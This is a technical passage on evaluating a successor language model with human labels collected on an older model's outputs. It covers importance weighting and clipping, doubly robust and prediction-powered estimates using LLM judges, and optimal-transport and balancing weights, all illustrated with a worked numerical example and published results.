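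None of these checks needs human labels. If the old model is still available, the evaluator can generate another 100,000 responses from it and compute their weights. About ten would be of the one-in-ten-thousand kind, so the evaluator would see the weight of 1,000. This adds no labels, but it lets the evaluator estimate much more reliably how many will be left after weighting.

### Clipping, powers and trimming

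When a few weights dominate, the evaluator can reduce them, which adds some bias but lowers the variance. Clipping replaces every weight above a cap C with C. Vehtari and colleagues describe a rule by Ionides that sets C at √n times the mean weight, which guarantees a finite variance if the weights have a finite mean.

Suppose one of 2,000 labelled outputs has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have weights of 0.9. That output has 36% of the total weight, so one rater's decision changes the self-normalised estimate by 0.36. Ionides' rule caps its weight at about 63, which reduces its share to 3.4%. This makes the estimate much more stable, but this kind of output makes up 10% of what the successor writes, so the clipped estimate gives it only a third of the weight it should have.

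If labels are never negative, clipping can only lower the plain weighted estimate. The bias is minus the mean of (w − C) · g under p, counting outputs with weights of C or less as zero. Dividing by the sum of the clipped weights removes the general tendency to underestimate, but the reweighted outputs still resemble the successor's less than they should.

Shimodaira's compromise raises each weight to a power a between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian case, this moves the centre of the reweighted cloud only a fraction a of the way from the old model's centre to the successor's, and the share of labels left rises from exp(−δ²) to exp(−a²δ²). At 90% accuracy, a power of one half raises the ESS from 3 to about 390, but the estimate is then for a hypothetical model halfway between the two. If acceptance changes linearly between the centres, the estimate includes exactly half of the difference in their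 scores.

Trimming drops the labels with the largest weights. The estimate then covers only the part of the successor's output that the old model wrote relatively often, and leaves out whatever is most distinctive about the successor.

The table applies each remedy to the worked example and gives the self-normalised estimate:

| Treatment of the weights | Effective sample size | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
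| Unchanged | 958 | 0.767 |
| Clipped at 1.5 | 1,154 | 0.754 |
| Clipped at 1 | 1,400 | 0.740 |
| Power of one half | 1,540 | 0.733 |
| Power of one quarter | 1,871 | 0.713 |
| All equal | 2,000 | 0.695 |
| Trimmed above 2 | 1,400 | 0.650 |

Lower caps and powers raise the ESS and bring the estimate closer to the old model's 0.695. When all the weights are equal, the estimate is exactly 0.695. An earlier version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) notes that equal weights amount to using the original distribution unchanged. If acceptance steadily rises or steadily falls as the weight increases, capping the weights or lowering the power always gives a self-normalised estimate between the old model's score and the fully weighted one.

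Trimming moves the estimate in the same direction but can move it too far. Here it removes all the long answers, so the estimate is just the acceptance rate for short ones, which is below the old model's score.

A higher ESS after such changes is therefore not evidence of a better estimate, and in Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark it accompanied failure. The worked example needs no remedy because its largest weight is only 2.333. Clipping at 1.5 would lower the standard error only slightly and would move the estimate by 0.013, about one standard error.

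Vehtari and colleagues propose smoothing the largest weights instead of clipping them all to the same value. They replace these weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted Pareto distribution, none above the largest original weight, so the weights still differ from one another. In a simulation with exponential distributions, smoothing had a smaller bias than Ionides' rule but a slightly larger variance. Its overall error was lower than that of unmodified weights in every case they tried in that simulation, and usually lower than that of clipping. Smoothing can't recover kinds of output that are missing from the sample, and Vehtari and colleagues recommend against relying on it when k̂ is above the threshold.

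For labels between 0 and 1, clipping can't change the plain estimate by more than it changes the mean weight. In the worked example, a cap of 1.5 lowers the mean weight from 0.9 to 0.65, so the plain estimate can fall by at most 0.25. It falls by 0.20, from 0.69 to 0.49. As with the representation, the evaluator should choose the cap before seeing any estimates, because caps between 0.286 and 2.333 can produce any self-normalised score from 0.695 to 0.767.

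## Adding a predictor of the labels: doubly robust estimates

Weighting reduces the information in the old labels, but an evaluator can often add information by using a predictor of the labels, also called an outcome model. The predictor is usually a language model used as a judge. It reads a prompt and response and predicts the label people would give. It can rate all of the successor's outputs, even those unlike anything the old model wrote.

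Averaging these predictions over the successor's outputs gives the direct estimate, which uses no weights. It is wrong by the judge's average error on those outputs. The old labels can reveal part of that error, because the judge can rate the old outputs too. The human label minus the judge's prediction is the residual. The doubly robust estimate adds the weighted average residual to the direct estimate:

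estimate = (1/N) Σ ĝ(z̃_j) + (1/n) Σ ŵ(z_i) · [y_i − ĝ(z_i)]

Here ĝ is the predictor, ŵ the estimated weight, y_i the human label of old output z_i, and z̃_j one of the successor's outputs. The formula comes from 1994 work on missing data by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, and Dudík and colleagues used it to evaluate policies.

Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023. PPI suits cases where the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution. Xiang and colleagues show that if the two models' outputs differ, PPI is biased unless the average residual is the same for both models.

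### The three estimates in the worked example

Suppose the judge predicts acceptance rates of 0.55 for short answers, 0.85 for long ones and 0.90 for those that cite documents. People would accept the document-citing answers at a rate of 0.60, but the evaluator doesn't know this. The successor's true score is then 0.13 + 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.75.

The direct estimate is 0.20 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.795. The average residual is +0.10 for the old model's short answers and −0.05 for its long ones. Without weights, the correction is 0.70 × 0.10 − 0.30 × 0.05 = +0.055, which raises the estimate to 0.85. With weights, the correction is 0.20 × 0.10 − 0.70 × 0.05 = −0.015, which lowers the estimate to 0.78.

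| Estimate | Value | Error from short answers | Error from long answers | Error from document-citing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.795 | −0.020 | +0.035 | +0.030 |
| Unweighted correction (ordinary PPI) | 0.850 | +0.050 | +0.020 | +0.030 |
| Doubly robust | 0.780 | 0 | 0 | +0.030 |

The unweighted correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction. Most of the old answers are short, and the judge underrates short answers, so the average residual is positive. But the successor writes mostly long answers, which the judge overrates.

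The weighted correction removes the error for both kinds of answer that people have rated. The remaining error of 0.03 comes entirely from the document-citing answers, which make up a tenth of the successor's output and are overrated by the judge by 0.30. People rated no old answers of this kind, so there are no residuals to correct the judge's 0.90, and the estimate uses it unchanged.

Dividing the correction by the mean weight of 0.9 would make it −0.017 and the estimate 0.778. This is slightly closer to the true value, but only because it assumes that the judge's average error on the rated kinds of answer also applies to answers that cite documents.

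### Why the two errors multiply

Under full overlap, the reweighting identity applies to the residual as well as the label. The successor's true score is therefore the mean of ĝ under q plus the mean of w · (g − ĝ) under p. The doubly robust estimate has the same expected value, except that ŵ replaces w. Subtracting one from the other gives

bias = mean of (ŵ − w) · (g − ĝ) under p

If the successor writes outputs that the old model could not, this error has a second part, equal to their share of q times the predictor's average error on them. In the worked example, the first part is zero and the second is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03.

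Errors in the weights do much less harm to the doubly robust estimate because they are multiplied by the predictor's errors. Clipping the weight of long answers at 1.5 lowered the plain weighted estimate by 0.20, because the missing weight multiplies an acceptance rate of 0.80. The same clipping raises the doubly robust estimate by only 0.0125, because the missing weight multiplies an average residual of −0.05.

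A predictor can also reduce the error from a representation that is too coarse. In the earlier variant of the example, people accepted 95% of long answers that began directly and 65% of other long answers, and giving both the same weight made the estimate 0.075 too low. If a judge predicts 0.90 for the direct answers and 0.70 for the others, its residuals are +0.05 and −0.05, and the same weights make the estimate only 0.025 too low. A judge that gives both kinds of answer the same prediction would not help.

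### What double robustness promises

The estimate is called doubly robust because its bias is zero if either the weights or the predictor is exactly right. With correct weights and full overlap, even a very inaccurate predictor causes no bias. The weights can also be badly wrong, or all set to 1, without causing bias if the predictor is right.

Both conditions are hard to meet. A correct predictor gives the average human label for every output, or at least for every set of outputs that share a representation. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time may still be far from correct if its mistakes favour one style. For outputs that the old model could not write, the estimate depends entirely on the predictor, because no choice of weights can correct the predictor's errors there.

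If the weights and the predictor are both wrong, the estimate is biased only if their errors are related, for example if the judge overrates the same answers whose weights are too low. Under full overlap, the bias is at most the root-mean-square error of the weights times that of the predictor.

Double robustness also doesn't guarantee a useful correction in a sample of ordinary size. Xiang and colleagues prove that when overlap is weak, the correction can be close to zero, which leaves the direct estimate's error almost unchanged.

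### The variance and what the judge can reduce

If the two sets are independent and we treat ŵ and ĝ as fixed, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of ĝ under q) / N + (variance of ŵ · (y − ĝ) under p) / n

The first part is usually small because N is large. In the worked example, where N = 10,000, it is 0.0000015. The second part is 0.000139, about ninety times as large. The doubly robust estimate therefore has a standard error of 0.0119, compared with 0.0208 for the plain weighted estimate and 0.0131 for the self-normalised estimate.

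The judge therefore adds little precision to the self-normalised estimate here. It gives every long answer the same prediction, although people accept some and reject others, and the weights magnify that variation. Even if it predicted the acceptance rate of each kind of answer perfectly, the standard error would be 0.0117.

A judge that could distinguish good long answers from bad ones would help more. If it halved the variance of the residuals within each kind, the standard error would be about 0.0083. Disagreement between raters limits how much any predictor can help, because none can predict which rater will see an answer.

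### The judge's score as a feature

Instead of using the judge's score as the prediction, the evaluator can treat it as a feature and use human labels to learn how it relates to people's answers. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a language model's output. A biased score can then be useful if people's answers tend to vary with it. In one of the paper's studies, language models that imitated individual shoppers predicted purchases 30% of the time, while people bought 44% of the time.

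In another study, people chose between hypothetical vaccines, and GPT-4o predicted their choices with 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Lu and colleagues estimated people's preferences using 200 human-labelled choices and compared the results with estimates based on the full data. The average error was 19.0% with the human labels alone, 29.2% with ordinary PPI, and 16.2% when they used embeddings of GPT-4o's reasoning as features.

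The labelled and unlabelled choices in that comparison came from the same population, so it provides little evidence about the effect of changing models. It does show that correcting with a weak judge's raw predictions can be worse than using no judge, while using the same judge as a feature can help.

In the worked example, the evaluator could fit a straight line from the judge's score to the human label. In the old labels, answers with a score of 0.55 have an acceptance rate of 0.65, and those with a score of 0.85 have a rate of 0.80. The line through these two points predicts 0.825 for the document-citing answers, and the estimate becomes 0.7725. This is closer to the truth than 0.78, but it still relies on extrapolation, because the evaluator can't tell from the old labels whether a high score means the same thing for an answer that cites documents.

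### Cross-fitting the predictor

A language model used as the predictor needs no further precautions if it has never seen the old labels. An evaluator who trains or recalibrates a predictor on those labels must not use it to compute residuals for the same labels. If the predictor had memorised all 2,000 labels, its residuals would be zero, so the doubly robust estimate would equal the direct one, however poor the predictor was on new outputs.

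The evaluator can reuse the classifier's five folds and fit a predictor alongside the classifier each time. For each held-out fold, the evaluator corrects the predictor's average prediction over the successor's outputs by adding that predictor's weighted average residual on the fold. The evaluator then averages the five results. Lu and colleagues cross-fit their predictor in this way, but train the classifier on a separate part of the labelled data or on an outside sample.

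### How accurate both parts must be

Lu and colleagues explain why adding the residual correction makes estimated weights safer to use. If the weights are right, a small change in ĝ shifts the average prediction and the weighted average residual by equal and opposite amounts. If the predictor is right, a small change in ŵ multiplies residuals that average zero. Near the truth, small errors in either ĝ or ŵ therefore cancel to a first approximation. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality. The plain weighted estimate lacks it because errors in its weights multiply the labels themselves.

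What matters is then the product of the two errors. The product-rate condition requires

(root-mean-square error of ŵ) × (root-mean-square error of ĝ)

to shrink faster than 1/√n. Both errors can meet this condition by shrinking slightly faster than n^(−1/4), which many machine-learning methods achieve if the function they are learning is simple enough. A more accurate predictor can also make up for less accurate weights. Under this condition and a limit on the size of the true weights, Lu and colleagues prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, with a variance that corresponds to the formula above.

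For 2,000 labels, n^(−1/4) is 0.15. If both parts had errors of that size, the bias could be as large as 0.022, or nearly two standard errors. This is a worst case, but it shows that the bias in a given sample may not be negligible even if the condition holds in theory. The evaluator also can't measure the error of the weights directly, so the checks on measurable features are still necessary.

### A confidence interval

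If the product of the errors is small, estimating the two parts adds almost nothing to the variance. The evaluator can compute the variance from the sample and report the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the worked example, this interval is 0.757 to 0.803, which excludes the true score of 0.75. The interval accounts for variation from sampling outputs and raters, but not for the judge's error on answers that nobody has rated. More old labels would narrow the interval but leave its centre at 0.78.

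The simple interval can also fail under full overlap. If the weights are right in large samples but the predictor is not, the estimate still converges to the truth, but errors from fitting the weights no longer cancel, and the interval's formula omits them. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, derive the extra term for a related estimate. They note that fitting the weights can reduce the variance, so the simple interval may be too wide or too narrow.

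The bootstrap by prompt can account for the uncertainty from fitting the classifier and any trained predictor if the evaluator refits them on each of several hundred resamples. All copies of a prompt must stay in the same fold, or the predictor will be trained on labels it is then used to predict. If the two models answered the same prompts, resampling each prompt with both responses also accounts for the dependence between the two sets of responses. The judge doesn't need to be rerun, because its scores don't change.

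The bootstrap measures how much the estimate varies, so it won't detect a mistake that every refit repeats. It can also be unreliable for very flexible predictors or when a few labels have most of the weight.

### When both parts are somewhat wrong

In practice, neither the weights nor the predictor will be exactly right. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, questioned how useful double robustness is then. They studied how to estimate a population's average outcome when some outcomes are missing. The evaluator has the same problem, except that the missing outcomes are ratings. In their simulation, the model of the outcomes and the model of which outcomes were missing were both wrong, but not wildly.

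Many of the doubly robust estimates did better than simple weighting, but none did better than predicting the missing outcomes by ordinary regression, which corresponds to the direct estimate. Kang and Schafer concluded that, in at least some settings, two wrong models are no better than one. Methods that used weights were especially sensitive when the estimated probability of observing some outcomes was very small, because a few cases then received very large weights.

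Robins and colleagues replied in the same issue. They attributed the poor results to highly variable weights, and argued that regression did well because the simulation happened to suit it. When they swapped the observed and missing outcomes, regression lost its advantage. They also proposed doubly robust estimates that cannot fall outside the range of possible outcomes.

Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, describe the dispute as one between statisticians who prefer to model the outcomes and those who prefer to weight the observations. They welcome the choice of a simple problem because it exposes the main issues.

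The bias formula shows how both sides can be right. The direct estimate is wrong by the average of w times the residual, and the corrected estimate is wrong by the average of the weight error (ŵ − w) times the residual. The correction therefore helps if the second average is smaller in size than the first. In the worked example, ordinary PPI combines an inaccurate judge with inaccurate weights, and its error of 0.10 is more than twice the direct estimate's 0.045. With the right weights and the same residuals, the error falls to 0.03.

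A single large weight can also distort the estimate. Suppose the classifier gives an answer a weight of 40 when it should be 4, the judge predicts 0.85, and a rater rejects the answer. That label lowers the estimate by 40 × 0.85 / 2,000 = 0.017, instead of 0.0017. The direct estimate avoids this problem but keeps all of the judge's errors.

Reporting both estimates lets readers see how much depends on the weights. A small gap between them doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because its errors on different kinds of answers can cancel. Here the errors on short and long answers partly cancel, so the gap is only 0.015, little more than its standard error. The average residuals for each kind are more informative. The average for short answers is +0.10, about eight standard errors from zero, and the average for long ones is −0.05, about three standard errors from zero. If another successor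 wrote mostly short answers, the direct estimate would be much further off.

### Prediction-powered inference with covariate shift

The 2023 proposal by Angelopoulos and colleagues included a version for covariate shift, which weights the residuals by the density ratio and requires the analyst to know that ratio. This is the doubly robust formula with the true weights, so it is unbiased however accurate or inaccurate the judge is. An evaluator who has to estimate the ratio loses that guarantee.

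Zou and colleagues consider three possible targets: the labelled population, the unlabelled population, and the two combined. The second is the evaluator's case. They weight each label by the odds that an output like it is unlabelled, which corresponds to the classifier odds described earlier. They also add a number ω that controls how much the predictions count:

estimate = weighted mean label + ω · (mean prediction for the target − weighted mean prediction for the labelled set)

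Both weighted means are self-normalised. With ω = 0 the estimate doesn't use the predictions, and with ω = 1 it has the doubly robust form. Zou and colleagues choose ω from the data to minimise the variance. In large samples, the estimate is then at least as precise as one from the weighted labels alone, however poor the judge is.

In the worked example, the best ω would be 0.5 if the unlabelled set were very large, because acceptance rises half as much as the judge's score between short and long answers. The estimate is then 0.767 + 0.5 × (0.795 − 0.783), or 0.7725, the same as with the recalibrated judge. But choosing ω this way protects only against extra variance. If the weights are wrong and ω is below 1, even a perfect predictor can't fully correct the estimate.

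The main results of Zou and colleagues assume that the probability of having a label is known for every output. They extend these results to estimated probabilities only for the combined population, and state that the other two cases are analogous. The extension requires a well-behaved estimate of the probability, such as one from a correctly specified parametric model. This requirement is hard for a classifier trained on embeddings to meet.

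The doubly robust version by Lu and colleagues is closer to what an evaluator needs, because it allows for an estimated ratio and a flexible predictor. They show that if the ratio is known, the estimate with the predictor is at least as precise in large samples as one from weighted human labels alone. They don't guarantee this when the ratio is estimated.

*Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (Li, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) covers the opposite situation, where there are a few labels from the target population and large unlabelled sets from other populations. The method reweights the predictions for those sets to resemble the target, and corrects them with unweighted residuals from the target's labels. An evaluator could use it to add information from the old model's unrated outputs, but only after collecting some ratings of the successor.

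Their method can combine several predictors, and sets how much each one counts to make the confidence region as small as possible. In one of their examples, each of two predictors captures a different half of the predictable variance in the outcome. Using both equally leaves half as much of that variance as using either one alone. Several judges might complement one another in the same way, though judges with the same biases would add much less.

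Each version also assumes some form of overlap:

| Version | Where the labels are | Density ratio | Overlap assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | Source | Known | The source covers the target |
| Zou and colleagues | Source | Known in the main results | The probability of having a label stays away from 0 and 1 |
| Lu and colleagues | Source | Estimated | The ratio never exceeds some fixed limit |
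| Li and colleagues | Target | Estimated | The squared ratio has a finite mean |

Zou and colleagues' assumption limits the weights both above and below. If the unlabelled set is five times as large as the labelled one and the probability of having a label is always between 1% and 99%, every weight lies between about 0.002 and 19.8. The lower limit means that the successor must also be able to write everything the old model wrote. The reweighting identity doesn't require this, and Lu and colleagues need only the upper limit.

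Li and colleagues allow unbounded weights as long as the chi-square divergence is finite, but they need a more accurate estimate of the ratio. Their weights multiply predictions instead of residuals, so the bias from estimating the ratio must shrink faster than 1/√N_s, where N_s is the size of the unlabelled set. A better predictor doesn't relax this requirement.

The document-citing answers violate the overlap condition in every version that relies on the old labels, because their probability of having a label is zero and their density ratio is infinite. A classifier trained on embeddings would still give them finite odds, so the software would run without an error and report the interval from 0.757 to 0.803.

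## Matching old outputs to new ones instead of estimating a ratio

An evaluator can also skip the density ratio and weight the old outputs so that, as a group, they resemble the successor's. Kernel mean matching does this by comparing average features. Xiang and colleagues' method, OTROPE, compares individual outputs, using the distance between the embeddings of each old output and each of the successor's. It doesn't need token probabilities or a classifier.

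### The transport problem

Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, when moving probability costs the amount moved times the distance. Let C_ij be the distance between old output i and the successor's output j, and let Γ_ij be the probability moved between them. Each of the successor's N outputs must receive a total of 1/N, so the method minimises

Σ Γ_ij · C_ij, subject to Γ_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_i Γ_ij = 1/N for every j

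The weight of old output i is the total mass it sends to the new outputs, w_i = Σ_j Γ_ij. These weights sum to 1, while density ratios average 1, so a transport weight of w_i corresponds to a ratio of n · w_i. OTROPE uses the doubly robust estimate with w_i in place of ŵ(z_i) / n.

Because there is no limit on how much weight one old output can supply, the optimal transport plan gives each of the successor's N outputs its whole 1/N from the nearest old output, as Reygner and Touboul (2020) prove in *Reweighting samples under covariate shift using a Wasserstein distance criterion*. The weight w_i is then the share of the successor's outputs whose nearest labelled neighbour is i, and each of those outputs gets that neighbour's residual. If one of 2,000 old answers is nearest to 50 of the successor's 10,000, its weight is 0.005, which corresponds to a density ratio of 10. *Estimation based on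 nearest neighbor matching* (2021) connects this kind of matching to density-ratio estimation, so matching does not entirely avoid the ratio.

In the worked example, suppose the document-citing answers lie closest to the old model's long answers, and the borrowed residuals equal the average for each kind of answer. The estimate is then 0.795 + 0.20 × 0.10 − 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.775, compared with a doubly robust estimate of 0.78 and a true score of 0.75. Transport lowers the judge's score for document-citing answers by 0.05, the amount by which the judge overrates long answers, but the judge overrates document-citing answers by 0.30.

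Relying on a single neighbour is risky when raters disagree. If the embedding recorded only the kind of answer, all 600 long answers would be equally near, and Reygner and Touboul's rule for ties would choose the first in the list. One rater's decision would then determine the correction for 80% of the successor's output. Reygner and Touboul prove that one neighbour is not enough, even with unlimited data, if the successor has a positive probability of producing one particular point and labels at that point vary. Averaging over several neighbours solves this if their number grows with n, but more slowly than n.

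Xiang and colleagues spread the supply over several neighbours by adding an entropy penalty of strength λ. They scale the distances so that the largest is 1. The probability moved between two outputs is exp(−C_ij / λ) multiplied by a factor for each output. Other things equal, an old output that is 0.1 closer supplies 7.4 times as much when λ is 0.05, and 2.7 times as much when λ is 0.10.

More smoothing can make the weights less equal. Xiang and colleagues start from equal weights and adjust them to lower the transport cost. With extreme smoothing, the transport plan doesn't depend on distance, and the cost is lowest when all the weight is on the old output with the smallest average distance to the successor's outputs. The evaluator should therefore compute the effective sample size of transport weights too.

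### What the method assumes, and how slowly it improves

Suppose we use an old output's residual for a successor output at distance δ from it. If residuals change by at most L per unit of distance, this introduces an error of at most L · δ. Averaged over all outputs, the error in the correction is at most L times the transport distance between the reweighted old outputs and the successor's distribution.

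This argument assumes that, after embedding, the support of q lies inside that of p and both supports are bounded. As with other representations, the first assumption is easier to satisfy than overlap between exact texts. Xiang and colleagues check it with nearest-neighbour distances. Reygner and Touboul show that if it fails, the average distance to the nearest neighbour converges, as labels accumulate, to the average distance between the successor's outputs and the closest text the old model could write. The average distance therefore does not shrink to zero, however many labels are added.

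The residual must also be a smooth function of the embedding. This assumption fails if a wrong digit in a calculation barely changes the embedding but greatly changes the residual. Taken literally, the assumption also rules out disagreement between raters, since each embedding can have only one residual.

To derive a rate, Xiang and colleagues add a condition on how densely the old outputs surround the successor's. Within a small radius η of any successor output, p must have probability of at least c · η^d₀, where c is a constant. The exponent d₀ is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the embeddings really vary. The error is then of order

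N^(−1/2) + n^(−1/d₀) + N^(−1/d)

where d is the dimension of the embedding. Xiang and colleagues estimated d₀ from how quickly the share of old outputs within a given radius grows with that radius. It was about 24 for Chatbot Arena and 29 for RewardBench 2, a set of model responses with human preferences. They averaged these shares over the successor's outputs, which can hide individual outputs with hardly any old neighbours.

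| Intrinsic dimension d₀ | n^(−1/d₀) after doubling n | Labels needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the rate of an ordinary average) | 71% of its old value | 4 times as many |
| 24 | 97.2% | 17 million times as many |
| 29 | 97.6% | 537 million times as many |

In 24 dimensions, going from one label to 2,000 lowers this term only from 1 to 0.73, so more labels of the same kind barely improve the guarantee. Random variation in the labels weakens it slightly, slowing Reygner and Touboul's rate for nearest-neighbour estimates from n^(−1/d) to n^(−1/(d+2)). The best number of neighbours in their analysis grows as n^(2/(d+2)), which is only about 2 for 2,000 labels in 24 dimensions, ignoring constants.

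These bounds cover the worst case over all smooth residuals, so the actual error may be much smaller. The N^(−1/d) term also looks pessimistic. Without smoothing, the correction is an average of N borrowed residuals, and its random variation shrinks as 1/√N for a fixed labelled set. The correction is also more accurate when the judge's errors are small or nearly constant. If the judge's predictions are never off by more than α, the correction is off by at most 2α, because the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. This guarantee requires the judge to be accurate on every output, not just on average.

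### Why doubly robust corrections can vanish

Xiang and colleagues motivate their method with the proposition that doubly robust corrections can vanish under weak overlap, which follows from a bound on the correction's size. Suppose no residual is larger than C in size, and the mean weight in a sample is at most a, which is usually tiny when overlap is weak. The correction is then at most C · a in size, so if the direct estimate is wrong by at least b, the doubly robust estimate is still wrong by at least b − C · a.

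The mean weight averages 1 over repeated samples, so if it is below 0.1 in 95% of them, it must average at least 18 in the other 5%. Most samples then give almost no correction and a few give a very large one, which is why the proposition also implies a high variance.

A simulation with 1,000 labels and known ratios illustrates this. At the second-largest of five shifts, the mean weight was at most 0.0006 in 95% of samples. In the samples that met the proposition's conditions, the smallest doubly robust error was 9.85, the same as the lower limit for the direct estimate. At the two smallest shifts, the bound was negative and therefore uninformative.

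Transport weights avoid this failure because they always sum to 1. Self-normalising the density ratios, which means dividing them by their sum, would also stop the correction from vanishing, though it could leave a few labels with most of the weight. The proposition is therefore a reason to use self-normalised weights, but only partly a reason to use transport.

### Results on models that people had already rated

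For Chatbot Arena, Xiang and colleagues used votes on Koala-13B, an open chat model from 2023, to estimate the win rates of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo against four weak open models. The true win rates were 0.755 for GPT-4 and 0.607 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For RewardBench 2, they used labels on responses from three Llama and Qwen models to estimate results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for a mixture of Claude's and people's responses. The true values were 0.843 for Claude and 0.870 for the mixture.

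Xiang and colleagues used five small language models as judges and combined them either by majority vote or with a small neural network trained on the labels. The table shows mean absolute errors over ten repeats.

| Target | Judges combined by | Plain weighting | Unweighted correction | Doubly robust | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Network | 0.414 | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.049 |
| GPT-4 | Vote | 0.414 | 0.124 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
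| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Network | 0.272 | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Vote | 0.272 | 0.108 | 0.093 | 0.013 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Network | 0.273 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.103 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Vote | 0.273 | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.088 |
| Claude and people | Network | 0.263 | 0.105 | 0.129 | 0.071 |
| Claude and people | Vote | 0.263 | 0.097 | 0.123 | 0.066 |

OTROPE had the lowest error in every row. Both OTROPE and the unweighted correction also beat a much larger judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, whose uncorrected errors ranged from 0.153 to 0.228. Since the unweighted correction beat it in every row too, the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 shows the value of old labels more than that of transport.

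Removing parts of the method supports the same reading. For the mixture of Claude and people, the error was 0.296 with the judges' vote alone and 0.258 with transport weights on the labels alone. An unweighted correction reduced the vote's error to 0.097, and weighting the correction by transport reduced it to 0.066, so most of the improvement came from the correction itself rather than the weighting. Xiang and colleagues suggest that transport works better on residuals than on labels because a good judge removes the main variation in the labels and leaves smoother residuals.

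OTROPE's advantage depends on how the text is represented. With word frequencies instead of the embedding, the doubly robust estimate had a lower error than OTROPE in one of the four Chatbot Arena comparisons (0.105 against 0.114) and tied with it in another at 0.006. Keeping 64 principal components instead of 128 raised OTROPE's errors for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.076 and 0.106, almost as high as the unweighted correction's 0.080 and 0.108.

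In simulations, OTROPE beat both density-ratio methods by wide margins, but it used a two-dimensional embedding in which one dimension was the exact direction that determined the outcome. No evaluator has such an embedding for text. Even with this embedding, five times as many labels reduced OTROPE's error only from 3.60 to 2.71 when the shift was large. When the spread of the outputs changed but their average did not, the unweighted correction did slightly better than OTROPE.

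### How far to trust the comparison

The ten repeats provide much less independent evidence than they seem to, because they used almost the same labels. Each repeat drew 1,600 of 1,615 votes for Chatbot Arena and 1,400 of 1,408 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even so, with majority voting on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OTROPE's error had a standard deviation of 0.083, compared with 0.007 for the unweighted and doubly robust estimates. The judges' votes and the target set did not change between repeats, so leaving out different sets of eight labels apparently moved the estimate a lot. This suggests that a few labels had much of the weight.

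Better-calibrated or self-normalised versions of the density-ratio methods might also have narrowed the gap. Xiang and colleagues did not divide the classifier's weights by their sum. The result for GPT-4 doesn't look like the vanishing correction in their proposition, because weights near zero would have given plain weighting an error near 0.755, and its actual error was 0.414. On Chatbot Arena, the doubly robust errors were within 0.015 of the unweighted ones, so the classifier's weights may have been close to constant.

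Xiang and colleagues set the smoothing parameter λ separately for each target, from 0.05 for GPT-4 to 0.10 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. They say they based the choice on how hard the sets were to match and on computing time. The value of λ made little difference for GPT-4, where errors were between 0.042 and 0.054 across that range, but they report no such test for the other targets. An evaluator without the successor's labels should fix λ in advance.

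They also computed residuals on the same labelled votes they had used to train the network that combines the judges, which can make the residuals too small. The majority vote avoids this problem. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and going from Koala-13B to GPT-4 is a much larger step than most evaluators face between successive releases. The theory provides a rate but no confidence interval, and the experiments don't test one. If the bias shrinks as slowly as n^(−1/24), an interval based only on sampling variance would eventually be centred too far from the true value.

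### Balancing averages instead of whole distributions

Transport is one of several ways to choose weights that make two groups alike. Dunipace (2021), in *Optimal Transport Weights for Causal Inference*, had already proposed transport weights for any source and target population. Kong, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Covariate balancing using the integral probability metric for causal inference*, take a chosen set of functions and find the weights that minimise the largest difference between the two groups' averages of any function in the set. They prove that the estimate can converge to the truth without a correct model of either the weights or the outcome.

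The choice of functions determines what the evaluator must assume. Transport covers every function that varies smoothly with the embedding, which is why its guarantee improves slowly. Matching a short list of averages is much easier, but it removes bias only if the label, or the residual, is close to a weighted sum of the listed features.

Entropy balancing takes the second approach. As *A Framework for Covariate Balance using Bregman Distances* (2019) sets out, Hainmueller's 2012 method finds the weights closest to a set of starting weights that satisfy the balance constraints. With equal starting weights, the problem is to minimise

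Σ w_i · log(n · w_i), subject to Σ w_i = 1 and Σ w_i · φ(z_i) = (1/N) Σ φ(z̃_j)

where φ(z) is the list of features. *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing* (2020) uses such weights to carry the results of an experiment over to a different population, which closely resembles the evaluator's task.

The solution has weights proportional to exp(θ · φ(z_i)). *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (2021) notes that the odds in a logistic regression have the same form. Logistic regression chooses θ to best predict which model wrote each output, while entropy balancing chooses θ so that the averages match exactly. *Entropy balancing is doubly robust* (Zhao and Percival, 2015) shows that entropy balancing works if either the outcome is linear in the features or the logistic model is right, even though the method does not explicitly predict the outcome.

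Requiring exact balance can reveal missing support. If "cites documents" is one of the features in the worked example, its average is 0.10 for the successor but 0 under any weighting of the old outputs. No set of weights can match the two averages, so the evaluator learns that the old outputs lack something the successor produces. If that feature isn't included, the weights may look normal despite the gap.

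### When weights amount to a regression

*Augmented balancing weights as linear regression* (Bruns-Smith, Dukes and colleagues, 2023) studies weights that are a linear function of the features. When these weights balance the features exactly, the weighted mean of the old labels equals the prediction of an ordinary least-squares regression at the new model's average features.

The worked example illustrates this with the judge's score, which averages 0.64 for the old model and 0.795 for the successor. To match 0.795, the old model's long answers must have 81.7% of the weight and its short ones 18.3%. The weighted acceptance rate is then 0.183 × 0.65 + 0.817 × 0.80 = 0.7725. The earlier straight line between judge's score and human label, which the evaluator extended to predict 0.825 for document-citing answers, gives the same estimate.

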